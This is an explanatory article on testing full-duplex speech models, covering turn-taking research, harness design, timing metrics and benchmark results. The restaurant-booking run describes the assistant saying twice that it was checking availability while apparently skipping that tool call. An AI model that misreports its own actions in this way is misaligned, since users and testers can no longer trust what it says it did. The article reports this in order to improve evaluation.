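# Testing full-duplex speech models in simulated live conversation

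## What a full-duplex speech model is and what a test of it needs

A full-duplex speech model is an AI system that can listen and speak at the same time. The term comes from telecommunications, where it means that a system transmits and receives at once, as the DeepLearning.AI article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes. A half-duplex system, such as a walkie-talkie, alternates between the two. According to *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open full-duplex model, most voice assistants are still half-duplex and start to answer only after software detects that the user has stopped talking.

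A tester can examine a text chatbot by sending a message and reading the reply. A full-duplex model outputs sound (speech or silence) the whole time it takes sound in, so there is no clear point at which the message has ended and the reply has not yet begun. The tester therefore has to supply a conversation partner, a clock that both sides share, and a way to score a recording in which the two voices may overlap. The software that provides these is called a test harness.

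### How talking differs from typing

Someone typing to a chatbot ends a turn by pressing a key, but someone speaking has no such key. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, set out the rules that conversation analysts have worked with since the 1970s. Speakers build turns out of units such as clauses or phrases, and another person may come in at the end of each unit. If the speaker has picked who goes next, for instance by asking them a question, that person should start. Otherwise anybody may start, and if nobody does, the speaker can continue.

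That last rule is difficult for a machine. Almost any word or phrase can be a complete turn in the right context, so a caller who says "I'd like a table for Friday", stops to think and then adds "no, Saturday" has passed a point that looked just like the end of the turn. A silence within one person's speech is called a pause, and a silence between two speakers is called a gap. When a silence begins, the listener often can't tell which it will be.

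People also talk at the same time. The listener may say "mm-hmm" without trying to take the turn, which is called a backchannel, or may interrupt in order to take it. Overlap can also be accidental, for example when both people start speaking after the same silence. A speaker normally keeps talking after "mm-hmm" but stops after "wait, stop", so a system needs to identify the kind of overlap, as well as detect the other voice, to decide how to respond.

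In *Pauses, gaps and overlaps in conversations*, Heldner and Edlund (2010) measured the timing of about 61,000 speaker changes in three sets of recordings: Dutch conversations by phone and face to face, and Scottish English and Swedish sessions in which one person guides another along a route on a map. The medians were 110 to 130 milliseconds (ms), but they cover all speaker changes, including overlaps, which Heldner and Edlund entered as negative values. Later writers often misquote these medians as the length of the human gap. Silent gaps alone are a good deal longer.

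| Recordings | Median over all speaker changes | Median gap | Median pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 111 ms | 318 ms | no data |
| Scottish English | 110 ms | 470 ms | 580 ms |
| Swedish | 130 ms | 520 ms | 640 ms |

The most common value was a gap of about 200 ms. Around 40% of speaker changes overlapped, and fewer than 1% came within 10 ms of having no gap or overlap. The last column of the table matters most for machines, because pauses ran longer than gaps. Many systems wait for half a second of silence before they treat a turn as finished. In the Swedish recordings, 51% of gaps lasted that long, but so did 60% of pauses, and there were more pauses than gaps. A system with that rule would often interrupt a speaker who had only paused. It would also be slower than people usually are, since 70 to 82% of human speaker changes across the three sets happened sooner.

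Heldner and Edlund concluded that people don't really aim for one speaker at a time. Levinson and Torreira disagree, and point out that overlaps are short and fill less than 5% of the speech stream by their count, because one speaker usually drops out fast. Overlaps can be this short even if people don't aim for one speaker at a time. Levinson and Torreira also stress that preparing even a single word takes 600 ms or more, so a person who answers after 200 ms must have started preparing the answer while still listening.

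Other studies report different averages. A comparison of ten languages, summarised in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, found a mean of 208 ms after yes/no questions, with Japanese speakers at 7 ms and Danish speakers at 469 ms. *Human turn-taking development* cites newer work on 24 languages with an average of 59 ms. Two papers also question what such figures measure. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* cautions that many of the quick responses in recorded conversation are backchannels or begin with fillers, and *Overrated gaps* (2022) reports that speakers often weren't responding to the stretch of speech just before theirs. About 200 ms is a fair middle value for people, but the spread is wide. If a harness measures only silent gaps, its result should be compared with the 318 to 520 ms medians, not with the 110 ms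 figure.

### Three designs of system

The oldest design is the cascade, a chain of separate programs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a response and a third model to read it out. In *Moshi* (2024), Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues put the typical delay of such chains at several seconds. They add that tone of voice and background sounds are lost once the first program turns the audio into text.

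A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio without a separate transcription step, but it can still be half-duplex. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, for example, responded faster and kept more of the information lost in a transcript, but it still relied on a small extra program, a turn detector, to signal that the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026), writing from inside OpenAI in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that a turn detector cuts the user off if it triggers too early and makes the assistant sluggish if it triggers too late.

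Moshi, a 2024 model from the French laboratory Kyutai, works without the detector. It handles a conversation as three parallel streams: the user's audio, its own audio, and the text of what it is saying. According to *RetroThinker* (2026), a large network reads all three streams every 80 ms and predicts the next piece of text. A smaller network then predicts eight audio tokens, which a decoder turns into Moshi's voice. Moshi predicts silence in the same way as speech. The design doesn't mark turns, so it needs no special handling when a user talks over Moshi. Défossez and colleagues report a delay of 160 ms in theory and 200 ms in practice. An earlier research model, dGSLM, also kept the two voices in separate streams, but it could not run live. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) lists Moshi as the first open-source, real-time speech-to-speech dialogue system built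 on a spoken language model.

Later models mostly differ in how the user's voice gets into the language model. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?*, distinguish systems that cut both voices into short chunks and alternate them in one sequence from systems that, like Moshi, merge the voices at each time step. They also trained two versions of their own model, one that merged the voices and one that kept the user's speech in a separate memory. The merging version was better at answering spoken questions. But when it failed to stop for an interruption, the user's words tended to get mixed into its own sentence and make it incoherent, which the other version largely avoided. A test without interruptions would have shown only the merging version's advantage in answering questions.

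Among the other successors, NVIDIA's PersonaPlex adds control over voice and role, MoshiRAG fetches outside knowledge without going quiet, and NVIDIA's VoiceChat can operate external tools. PersonaPlex and VoiceChat also wait through users' pauses more often than Moshi does. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* includes scores from Full-Duplex-Bench 1.0, a benchmark that plays recorded users to a system. Moshi's latency was 0.265 seconds, which looks close to a human's, but it started talking in 98% of the natural pauses where it should have waited. The rate was 43% for PersonaPlex and 25.5% for VoiceChat's September 2026 release.

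OpenAI's GPT-Live reached ChatGPT in July 2026 and outside developers in September, when OpenAI published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). It combines a full-duplex voice model, which holds the conversation, with a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch). The voice model delegates requests that need search, longer reasoning or a tool to the text model, and can keep talking while it waits. Uberti and Malkani explain that audio travels on its own path, so a slow tool delays only its own result. The system under test includes both models and the tools, which gives a tester more places to look for a fault. The voice model may pass on the wrong request, the text model may carry out the right one badly, or the voice model may misreport what the text model did.

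### The five parts of a harness

Any harness for live conversation needs a caller, an audio channel, a clock, a recorder and a scorer. OpenAI's developer guide to testing GPT-Live illustrates all five with a run from September 9, 2026, in which the assistant takes a restaurant booking.

The caller is a second GPT-Live voice model with its own small backend (gpt-5.6-luna). It has a private goal, a persona and some facts, but no booking tools and no access to the expected outcome. Between 4.84 and 8.10 seconds, it asks for a table on August 7th. The audio channel carries that sentence to the assistant in 20 ms pieces and carries the assistant's sound back, without waiting for either side to finish. The channel also buffers some audio to keep playback smooth, so any delay the harness reports includes some that the harness itself adds.

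The clock can't stop during any of this, because GPT-Live expects an unbroken stream of audio. At 8.40 seconds the voice model delegates the request. At 9.80 the assistant says it will check, and at 11.64 it asks for a time, a party size and a name. The caller finishes giving these at 19.12. The assistant says "Checking that now" at 20.92 and gives the confirmation at 24.24. The recorder stores the conversation as 42 seconds of stereo sound, with the caller on the left and the assistant on the right, and a log of delegations and tool calls on the same timeline.

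The scorer then reports a mean response latency of 1.513 seconds. This is the average delay before the assistant's first sound, which came 1.70 seconds after the caller's opening request, 1.80 after the details and 1.04 after the goodbye. The mean is correct, but two of those three sounds were holding phrases, so it doesn't reflect the 5.12 seconds the caller waited for the actual confirmation.

The scorer also wrongly reported that the assistant had responded to only three of four opportunities, or 75%. The assistant had missed none, but the scorer counted the caller's farewell as two openings, and the assistant answered both with one goodbye. OpenAI acknowledges this and advises listening to the recording alongside the score. The run passed on content because the right reservation existed at the end, although the assistant had made only one of the two expected tool calls. Presumably it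 made the booking but skipped the availability check. A listener couldn't learn this from what the assistant said, because it said twice that it was checking.

### Fixed audio and live simulation

The caller is the part that varies most between harnesses. In a fixed-audio test, it plays speech prepared in advance, regardless of what the system does. In a live simulation, it reacts to what it hears. The first two stages of OpenAI's guide each play a single prepared request, using synthetic speech in one and preferably a human recording in the other. The third stage is a live simulation, which produced the restaurant run.

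With fixed audio, every system and every new version of a system receives exactly the same input, so the caller can't be the cause of a change in score. A tester can also change one condition at a time, for instance by adding noise or telephone filtering to the same sentence. But fixed audio can't adapt to what the assistant says, which becomes a problem from the second turn. If the restaurant caller were a recording, its line "7 p.m., please, for two under Maya" would fit only if the assistant had just asked for those details. If the assistant first asked whether the caller wanted to sit outside, the recording would answer a different question, and the tester would learn very little from the rest of the run.

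Fixed audio limits tests of timing in the same way. OpenAI says its own single-request stages cannot establish whether a system yields to an interruption or handles backchannels. Other fixed-audio tests place an interruption at a set point in the recording, but if a slow system hasn't started speaking by then, the interruption falls in silence. A live simulated caller can wait until the system is speaking before it interrupts. However, that caller is a second model with its own tendencies and errors, and what it says varies somewhat from run to run.

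### Why a transcript is not enough

Both kinds of test need the audio and its timing as well as the words, because a plain transcript puts one message after another and doesn't show where speech overlaps. Uberti and Malkani explain that, for ChatGPT's display, a server uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who has the floor, then divides the conversation into messages. A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant should not necessarily become its own message, and keeping the assistant's answer coherent takes priority even when the user spoke in the middle of it. This is sensible for a chat window, but a tester working from the same text would miss much of the evidence.

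In the restaurant run, the assistant's confirmation lasts from 24.24 to 28.36 seconds. If the caller had broken in at 26 seconds with "sorry, the eighth" and the assistant had kept talking to the end, the transcript could still show the confirmation followed by the correction. A reader would think the caller had waited for the assistant to finish and then changed their mind, and would not see that the assistant had failed to yield.

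Accurate start and end times for every line would restore the overlap. They are much easier to get when each voice has its own channel, because in a single mixed track software first has to guess which sound belongs to whom. Heldner and Edlund had separate channels in their Scottish and Swedish recordings, so they ran voice activity detection, which decides from the audio whether someone is speaking, on each person separately in steps of 10 ms. Comparing the two results put each step in one of four states: only the first person talking, only the second, both or neither.

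## Measuring turn-taking, overlap and delay

Benchmarks report events such as a reply, an interruption or a yield, so a scorer needs more than a record of who is talking at each moment. It also needs rules for identifying events from sound, including how loud a sound must be and how long a silence must last. Each benchmark sets its own rules, and this choice can change a score as much as testing a different system does.

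### From sound to events

Measuring turn-taking, overlap and delay first requires a rule for what counts as speech. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested three voice agents that negotiate freight rates. Its test harness cut the agent's channel into 20 ms frames and counted a frame as speech if its level was at least −44.3 dBFS, where 0 dBFS is the loudest level the format can hold. It joined speech frames less than 0.3 seconds apart into one run.

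Runs of speech must then be grouped into turns. *Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts with stretches of one person's speech that have more than 200 ms of silence on either side. Successive stretches by the same speaker form one turn if both parties are silent in between. If one person starts talking during the other's stretch, this counts as an interruption, which succeeds if that person is still talking when the stretch ends and fails if they stop first.

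Judged by timing alone, an "mm-hmm" would also count as a failed interruption, so backchannels need their own rule. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) treats any speech from the system as a backchannel if it lasts under a second and has fewer than two words. This is easy to automate, but a system that answers a question with a quick "Yes" gets no credit for answering. *TurnBench* (2026) uses human labels instead. It accepts an interruption if two of three labels agree that the newcomer took the turn, and it leaves failed attempts out of the score because they can't be told apart from successful ones when they begin.

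Scoring with a live harness takes less guesswork because the harness logs what its simulated caller does. If the caller sneezes at 33 seconds, the log records the sneeze at that time, and the scorer only has to work out how the system reacted.

### The main measures

Most benchmarks use some version of these five measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-over rate (also takeover rate) | Times the system took the turn ÷ moments tested | High after a finished turn, low during a pause |
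| Response latency | Start of the system's reply − end of the caller's speech | Low |
| Yield latency | Moment the system stops − start of the caller's interruption | Low |
| Interruption rate | Times the system started talking over the caller ÷ caller turns | Low |
| Selectivity | Coughs, backchannels and remarks to other people that the system ignored ÷ all of these | High |

Turn-over rate is the main measure of Full-Duplex-Bench. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) reports that version 1.0 has 353 prepared clips for pauses, 55 for backchannels, 119 for finished turns and 200 for interruptions. A high rate is good in some of these sets and bad in others, so a plain average would be meaningless. *DuplexCascade* (2026) therefore subtracts the rate from 1 wherever lower is better before averaging. That average weights the sets equally, so the 55 backchannel clips count as much as the 200 interruption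 clips.

The rate also doesn't reflect when the system spoke. *MTR-DuplexBench* points out that a model can give its whole answer while the user is still talking and be counted as having taken the turn, so it also requires the model to stay silent while the user speaks. According to *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026), Full-Duplex-Bench sets latency to zero if the system starts before the turn has ended, so starting too early improves the average. *TurnBench* instead records early starts as negative latencies, such as −0.5 seconds for a start half a second early. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) also reports how far each response latency is from a human reference for the same event, which penalises replies that come too early or too late.

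Another problem is how to measure latency when the expected response never occurs. *DuplexLedger* (2026) excludes samples with no valid stop from its yield latency, because entering them as zero would make a system that never stops look instant. Excluding them is better, but a system that ignores nine interruptions and stops quickly for the tenth will then have an excellent yield latency. A latency figure is therefore useful only when reported with the share of events it covers.

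These measures are mostly based on when sound occurs, not what it means. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which adapts Full-Duplex-Bench to French, counts this as an advantage because the timing measures work in any language. But the results depend on the conversation partner. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) paired full-duplex models with each other and found that the partner accounted for 65% of the variance in how often a model took the turn when the partner had finished. A turn-over rate from a live conversation therefore describes the pair as much as the system under test.

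### The rules of τ-Voice

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, built a benchmark in which a simulated customer phones a retail, airline or telecom company with a problem to solve. Its timing rules depend on three windows:

- If the caller interrupts, the system has to stop within 2 seconds.
- If the caller makes a backchannel, coughs or speaks to someone else while the system is talking, stopping within 1 second is an error.
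- If the system is silent and the caller coughs or speaks to someone else, starting to talk within 2 seconds is an error.

Ray and colleagues combine the results into four scores. Responsiveness averages the share of caller turns that got a response and the share of interruptions to which the system yielded. Latency averages response latency and yield latency. Selectivity averages the shares of backchannels, vocal tics (coughs, sneezes and sniffles) and remarks to other people that the system handled correctly. The interruption rate is a single measure, and it can exceed 100% because a system may interrupt the same turn several times.

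Yielding to an interruption and answering it need separate measures because a system can do one without the other. In Ray and colleagues' second-by-second record of a call with Google's model, the caller interrupts at 68 seconds with "Jigsaw first." The model correctly stops, but then stays silent for five seconds until the caller tries again.

### A worked example

The following call is invented, to keep the arithmetic short.

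| Time (s) | Caller | Assistant | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–2.00 | "I'd like a table for Friday" | silent | |
| 2.00–2.60 | silent | silent | Pause |
| 2.60–3.40 | "no, Saturday" | silent | Turn ends at 3.40 |
| 4.60–9.20 | | "Saturday's free. We have tables at six, at seven…" | Reply at 4.60 |
| 6.00–6.30 | "mm-hmm" | still talking | Backchannel |
| 8.00–9.40 | "Sorry, is that inside or outside?" | stops at 9.20 | Interruption at 8.00, yield at 9.20 |
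| 10.80–12.00 | | "That's on the patio." | Reply at 10.80 |

The response latencies are 1.20 seconds (4.60 − 3.40) and 1.40 seconds (10.80 − 9.40), with a mean of 1.30 seconds. The yield latency is 1.20 seconds (9.20 − 8.00). τ-Voice would report a latency of 1.25 seconds, the average of 1.30 and 1.20. The assistant answered both turns, yielded to the only interruption, kept talking through the only backchannel and never interrupted the user, so its other scores are perfect.

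If the scorer ends a caller's turn after half a second of silence, it counts the 0.6-second pause after "Friday" as the end of a turn that the assistant left unanswered. The response rate then falls from 100% to 67%, even though the assistant was right to wait.

The same kind of mistake, counting the farewell twice, lowered the restaurant run's response rate to 75%. OpenAI defines response rate as the share of completed caller requests that get a first sound from the assistant before a deadline. The timestamped transcript shows the farewell ("Wonderful. Thanks so much. Have a great day!") as a single stretch from 33.30 to 36.40 seconds. The call was so short that one miscounted turn lowered the rate by 25 percentage points. Averaging over many calls wouldn't remove the error if callers usually say goodbye like this.

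The scores also depend on the loudness threshold. If the assistant's first word, from 4.60 to 4.80, is too quiet for the scorer to detect, the first response latency rises from 1.20 to 1.40 seconds. A quiet "mm-hmm" may also fall below the threshold, and a scorer that works from audio alone would then miss that backchannel.

Shortening the yield window from 2 seconds to 1 has the largest effect, reducing the yield rate from 100% to zero. Real systems' scores are just as sensitive to the window. Popoca Moran and colleagues interrupted an agent built with the LiveKit framework 22 times. It stopped every time, and the middle half of its stopping times lay between 856 and 903 ms. *DuplexLedger* reports how often a system stops within 800 ms. At least three quarters of the agent's stops would have missed that cutoff, although nearly all would have fallen within τ-Voice's window.

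The system under test has its own silence threshold, which affects both its behavior and its scores. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) simulated agents on Turkish speech, where the median pause within a turn lasted 0.50 seconds. An agent that relied on silence alone had to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to avoid interrupting more than 10% of pauses. Most agents therefore add a second check. In the freight test, an agent built with the Pipecat framework waited for only 0.2 seconds of silence and split the caller's lines 513 times. LiveKit waited for 0.55 seconds and split them 43 times. But Pipecat rejoined the pieces before answering, and the two voices overlapped only once in its 77 calls.

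### What τ-Voice found

Ray and colleagues published these results in March 2026. They are averages across the three kinds of company, and the calls included background noise, varied accents, interruptions and backchannels.

| System | Latency | Responsiveness | Interruption rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-realtime-1.5 (February 2026) | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| Google, gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio (December 2025) | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |
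| xAI, grok-voice-agent (December 2025) | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |

One sentence in the paper describes Google's model as interrupting least, but OpenAI's has the lowest interruption rate in both the table and the appendix. The appendix also breaks the combined scores into their parts.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response latency | 1.39 s | 1.43 s | 1.15 s |
| Yield latency | 0.42 s | 0.86 s | 1.15 s |
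| Caller turns answered | 100% | 81% | 91% |
| Interruptions yielded to | 100% | 56% | 75% |
| Backchannels ignored | 2% | 85% | 93% |
| Vocal tics ignored | 5% | 34% | 58% |
| Remarks to others ignored | 10% | 45% | 21% |

OpenAI's lead in latency comes entirely from how fast its model stops talking. xAI's model was the fastest to answer, but it was also by far the most likely to start before the caller had finished. Even in calls without noise or interruptions, its rate was 44%, compared with 7% for Google and 1% for OpenAI.

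Yielding to the caller trades off against ignoring sounds that don't call for a reaction. OpenAI's model yielded to every interruption, but it also stopped for 98% of backchannels. A program that went quiet whenever the caller made any sound would score about the same. The simplest measure of whether a system can tell interruptions from backchannels is the share of interruptions it yielded to minus the share of backchannels it stopped for. The difference is 2 percentage points for OpenAI, 41 for Google and 68 for xAI, which is nearly the reverse of their order by responsiveness.

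The scoring windows may understate how often xAI's model wrongly stops for backchannels. The model took 1.15 seconds on average to yield to an interruption, but a stop after a backchannel only counts as an error within 1 second. If it reacted to "mm-hmm" as slowly as it did to interruptions, many of its wrong stops would have come too late to count. At OpenAI's average of 0.42 seconds, wrong stops would usually have been counted. Using the same window for interruptions and backchannels would remove this uncertainty.

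### Stops that would have happened anyway

When a system goes quiet just after a backchannel such as "mm-hmm", it may have reacted to the sound or reached a pause anyway. To distinguish the two, Popoca Moran and colleagues used a harness that waited until the system had talked for one second without a break, then played an interruption, a backchannel or nothing. They did this in 15 calls per system and counted the system as having stopped if a silence of at least 0.7 seconds began within the next 3 seconds.

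| Agent | Stopped after an interruption | Stopped after a backchannel | Stopped when nothing played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipecat 1.6.0 | 26 of 27 | 26 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| LiveKit Agents 1.6.8 | 22 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| GPT-Live (gpt-live-1) | 25 of 26 | 20 of 29 | 13 of 29 |

Pipecat and LiveKit clearly reacted to the backchannels. GPT-Live often pauses for about a second while it speaks, so it stopped 45% of the time even when the caller was silent. It stopped for 69% of backchannels, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.130), so these calls can't establish whether it reacted to backchannels at all. τ-Voice's error definitions don't include a comparison with moments when the caller is silent, so a system that pauses often would score lower on selectivity even if its pauses had nothing to do with the caller.

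Besides breaking up its sentence, an agent that stops for a backchannel can mistake it for agreement. In three of Pipecat's 15 calls and two of LiveKit's, the agent took an "ok" spoken over its offer as acceptance and registered a deal. GPT-Live never did this, but the numbers are small, and Popoca Moran and colleagues did not test them for significance.

### Where the delay begins and ends

Response latency depends on where it is measured. OpenAI publishes a turn-taking latency of 0.798 seconds for GPT-Live, while the caller in the freight test waited a median of 2.44 seconds. Both figures can be correct, because the model began its answer 0.80 seconds after the caller's last word, according to GPT-Live's own timestamps. Most of the remaining wait, about 1.37 seconds, was time in the network and in OpenAI's service, and a smaller part was playback on the tester's side.

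The choice of which sound ends the delay matters less, but it can still change a comparison. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured the delay until the first run of speech that lasted at least 0.6 seconds and wasn't just an "mm" or "ok". By that measure, GPT-Live was 0.17 seconds faster than Pipecat, a lead they could not distinguish from zero. When the delay was measured to the first sound of any kind, GPT-Live's median was 2.13 seconds and its lead was 0.47 seconds.

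The delays that frameworks report can understate the difference between them. Pipecat and LiveKit reported medians of 2.37 and 2.42 seconds, but the caller waited 2.62 seconds for Pipecat and 3.09 for LiveKit. Most of the unreported time was transport, including LiveKit's trip to a cloud server. Pipecat avoided that trip because it ran on the same machine as the harness. Popoca Moran and colleagues checked their measurement tool by replacing the agent with a program that answered after a known delay. The largest error on the Pipecat path was 86 ms.

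### Scoring each turn by what happened in it

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) combines these measures into one score per conversation. It scores each turn between 0 and 1, using a formula that depends on who interrupted whom, and averages the turn scores.

If nobody interrupted, only the response latency counts. The score is 0 if the system starts 500 ms or more before the caller finishes, and rises linearly to 1 at 500 ms after the end of the turn. It stays at 1 up to 2,000 ms and falls to 0 at 3,500 ms. For turns in which the system uses a tool, it stays at 1 up to 3,000 ms and falls to 0 at 5,000 ms.

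If the caller interrupted the system, the score is 1 − (yield latency ÷ 2,000 ms). If the system interrupted the caller, the score is the lowest of three numbers, each capped at 0.5:

- 0.5 × (1 − overlap ÷ 2,000 ms), where overlap is the total time both were talking
- 0.5 × (1 − (n − 1) ÷ 2), where n is the number of separate times the system talked over the caller
- the latency score for the silence before the system's next proper reply

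A turn with both kinds of interruption gets the lower of the two scores.

In the invented restaurant call, the first reply scores 1 and the interruption scores 0.4, because the assistant took 1.20 seconds to yield. The average is 0.7, below the 0.8 a conversation needs to pass. τ-Voice would have counted the same yield as a complete success. But EVA-Bench's formulas have no separate case for a backchannel, so they can't show the weakness τ-Voice found in OpenAI's model.

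On the latency curve, a reply after 200 ms, the most common gap between people, scores only 0.7, while a reply after two seconds scores 1. Bogavelli and colleagues chose these limits because the fastest systems they tested took about a second and most cascades took two to five, so a curve based on human timing would have given nearly every system a score close to zero. The curve is useful for ranking the systems of 2026, but a score of 1 doesn't mean humanlike timing, and a future system that replies as fast as a person would lose points.

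The three speech-to-speech models in the test (GPT-Realtime-1.5, GPT-Realtime-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live) averaged between 0.82 and 0.83. The seven cascades scored 0.28 to 0.58. Two hybrids, which process audio directly but use separate speech synthesis, scored 0.02 and 0.42. The gap is wide enough that the exact pass mark hardly matters. When Bogavelli and colleagues moved it from 0.50 to 0.95, 61 of 66 pairs of systems stayed in the same order on the overall experience score, which also includes conciseness and progress. However, they did not vary the latency curve, which is a more debatable choice than the pass mark.

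### A judge trained on human conversation

Arora and colleagues trained a model to assess whether a particular moment was a good one to speak. Windows and curves don't measure this. Two systems may overlap with the caller for the same number of seconds, one by offering well-timed encouragement and the other by cutting into sentences.

Arora and colleagues score a dialogue system by comparing its choices with the probabilities given by a judge model. The judge takes the last 30 seconds of a conversation, with both voices mixed together, and predicts which of five things will happen in the next 40 ms: the current speaker continues, the listener makes a backchannel, the turn changes, both compete for the turn, or nobody speaks. It consists of the audio encoder of Whisper, a speech recognition model, with one added layer that outputs a probability for each option. It was trained on 2,000 conversations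 from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls. If the system starts talking when the judge gives a turn change a low probability, its timing counts as poor.

On Switchboard calls kept out of training, the judge scored a ROC-AUC of 92.0, where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 91.5 and 91.0 on two other collections of human conversation, so what it learned also applied outside Switchboard.

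Arora and colleagues applied it to about four hours of conversation each with Moshi and with a cascade that used voice activity detection. Moshi did better on simple totals, with gaps between turns taking up 11.8% of the time compared with 32.4% for the cascade. But the judge's results indicated that Moshi interrupted too aggressively and at moments when people rarely would. Moshi also mostly kept talking when users interrupted it, whereas the cascade was more likely to yield. Both systems sometimes stayed silent when the user was ready to hand over the turn, and neither produced many backchannels. The eleven participants were mainly the researchers and their colleagues, so the findings are more convincing as a description of these two systems than of how the public would talk to them.

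The judge predicts what people usually do, which is not always what a caller wants. An assistant that breaks in to say "that card has expired" may be helpful even if people rarely interrupt at that moment. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) also warns that learned judges inherit the bias of the conversations they were trained on. Typical response times differ between languages, so a judge trained on American phone calls could give a low score to a system whose timing is normal for its callers.

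## Tests that play fixed audio

In a fixed-audio test, the harness streams a saved file of the caller's speech in short pieces, in real time, and records the system's audio output on the same timeline. Streaming faster would shorten the caller's pauses and let the system hear the end of a sentence too soon. A speech recogniser then gives a start and end time for each word of the reply, and the scorer compares these times with those of the caller's speech.

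The first two stages of OpenAI's guide play fixed audio. CRAWL uses synthesised speech, and WALK uses a saved recording. Running the same request in both stages helps to locate a fault. If the system books the right table in CRAWL but the wrong one in WALK, it can probably do the task, and the error more likely comes from something in the recording, such as an accent or a noisy line.

### Full-Duplex-Bench

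*Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure to test timing. Its first version has 727 short clips, 390 of human speech and 337 of synthetic speech, and each tests one moment in a conversation.

- Pauses: 216 clips come from Candor, a collection of 850 hours of spontaneous conversation, and contain a silence of 0.4 to 1.0 seconds inside one person's turn. Another 137 are synthetic. The system should stay silent.
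- Finished turns: 119 clips, also from Candor, end where the other person originally answered within 0.4 seconds. The harness adds five seconds of silence to give the system time to answer.
- Backchannels: an average of 59 people listened to each of 55 clips and said "hmm" or "yes" wherever they found it appropriate. The scorer compares the timing of the system's backchannels with theirs.
- Interruptions: in 200 synthetic clips, a caller speaks and then cuts in about seven seconds later with something else. Fifteen seconds of silence follow, and the language model GPT-4o rates the system's reply from 0 to 5.

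To compare backchannels, the scorer divides each clip into 200 ms windows and works out what share of the backchannels falls in each window, for the system (P) and for the human listeners (Q). It then calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, using their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The score is 0 if the timing of the system's backchannels exactly matches that of the human ones, and 1 if they never coincide. A system that makes only one backchannel can't do well on this measure. Even if it responds in a window that contains a fifth of the human responses, it scores 0.61, because people spread their responses over many windows. Gemini Live had the best score of the four systems in the 2025 paper, at 0.896.

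### Scores from 2025 and 2026

A system that never stops talking gets every finished turn right and every pause wrong, so these two rates need to be read together. The table subtracts the pause rate from the finished-turn rate, using only the Candor clips. Lin and colleagues ran the 2025 tests. The July and August results come from JSALT's *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs* (2026), an archive from a speech research workshop, and the October results come from Kim's *DiffuPlex* (2026).

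| System | Date | Spoke in a pause | Answered a finished turn | Difference (points) | Response latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 2025 | 98.0% | 94.1% | −3.9 | 0.265 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 2025 | 48.1% | 33.6% | −14.5 | 0.953 s |
| Gemini Live (gemini-2.0-flash-live-001) | 2025 | 31.0% | 65.5% | 34.5 | 1.301 s |
| PersonaPlex, voice NATF2 | July 2026 | 34.3% | 95.8% | 61.5 | 0.401 s |
| PersonaPlex, voice VARF0 | July 2026 | 71.8% | 98.3% | 26.5 | 0.020 s |
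| Raon-SpeechChat-9B | August 2026 | 88.0% | 100% | 12.0 | 0.017 s |
| Moshi | October 2026 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.000 s |
| PersonaPlex | October 2026 | 34.3% | 94.1% | 59.8 | 0.285 s |
| personaplex-rl-seamless | October 2026 | 30.1% | 100% | 69.9 | 0.124 s |

Freeze-Omni is an open system with a separate module that decides when to talk. Lin and colleagues suggest that this module helps it handle pauses, since it interrupted far fewer of them than Moshi did. But Freeze-Omni was even less likely to speak after a finished turn, so it may just have spoken less overall. Personaplex-rl-seamless, a version of PersonaPlex trained further with reinforcement learning, had the best result. Because early starts count as zero, Moshi's latency of zero in October means it started talking before the caller finished in nearly every clip.

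Other recent papers report the benchmark differently. *D2* (2026) gives pause handling as 100 minus the takeover rate on the synthetic clips, so its score of 72.2 for the model BayLing-Duplex means it spoke in 27.8% of them. BayLing-Duplex also took 5.57 seconds to answer a finished turn, and a system that slow could wait through a one-second pause without recognising it as a pause. *An LLM Is All You Need* claims that its system, which took about 30 hours to train on one processor, has the lowest takeover rate during pauses and the most backchannels among the open full-duplex systems it compares. The system's developers ran these tests themselves.

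### What identical clips can show

*Instruct-FD* (2026) points out that results from the first Full-Duplex-Bench are easier to reproduce than those from version 2, because the first version plays the same audio to every system, while version 2 uses a live examiner.

Fixed audio also makes it easier to trace a difference in scores to its cause. The two JSALT runs of PersonaPlex used the same model, clips, written prompts and random seed, and differed only in the short voice sample that sets how PersonaPlex sounds. PersonaPlex spoke in 23% of the synthetic pauses with the voice NATF2 and in 64% with VARF0. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference across 137 clips, so the voice almost certainly caused it. With a live caller, the difference could also have come from the caller pausing differently in the two runs.

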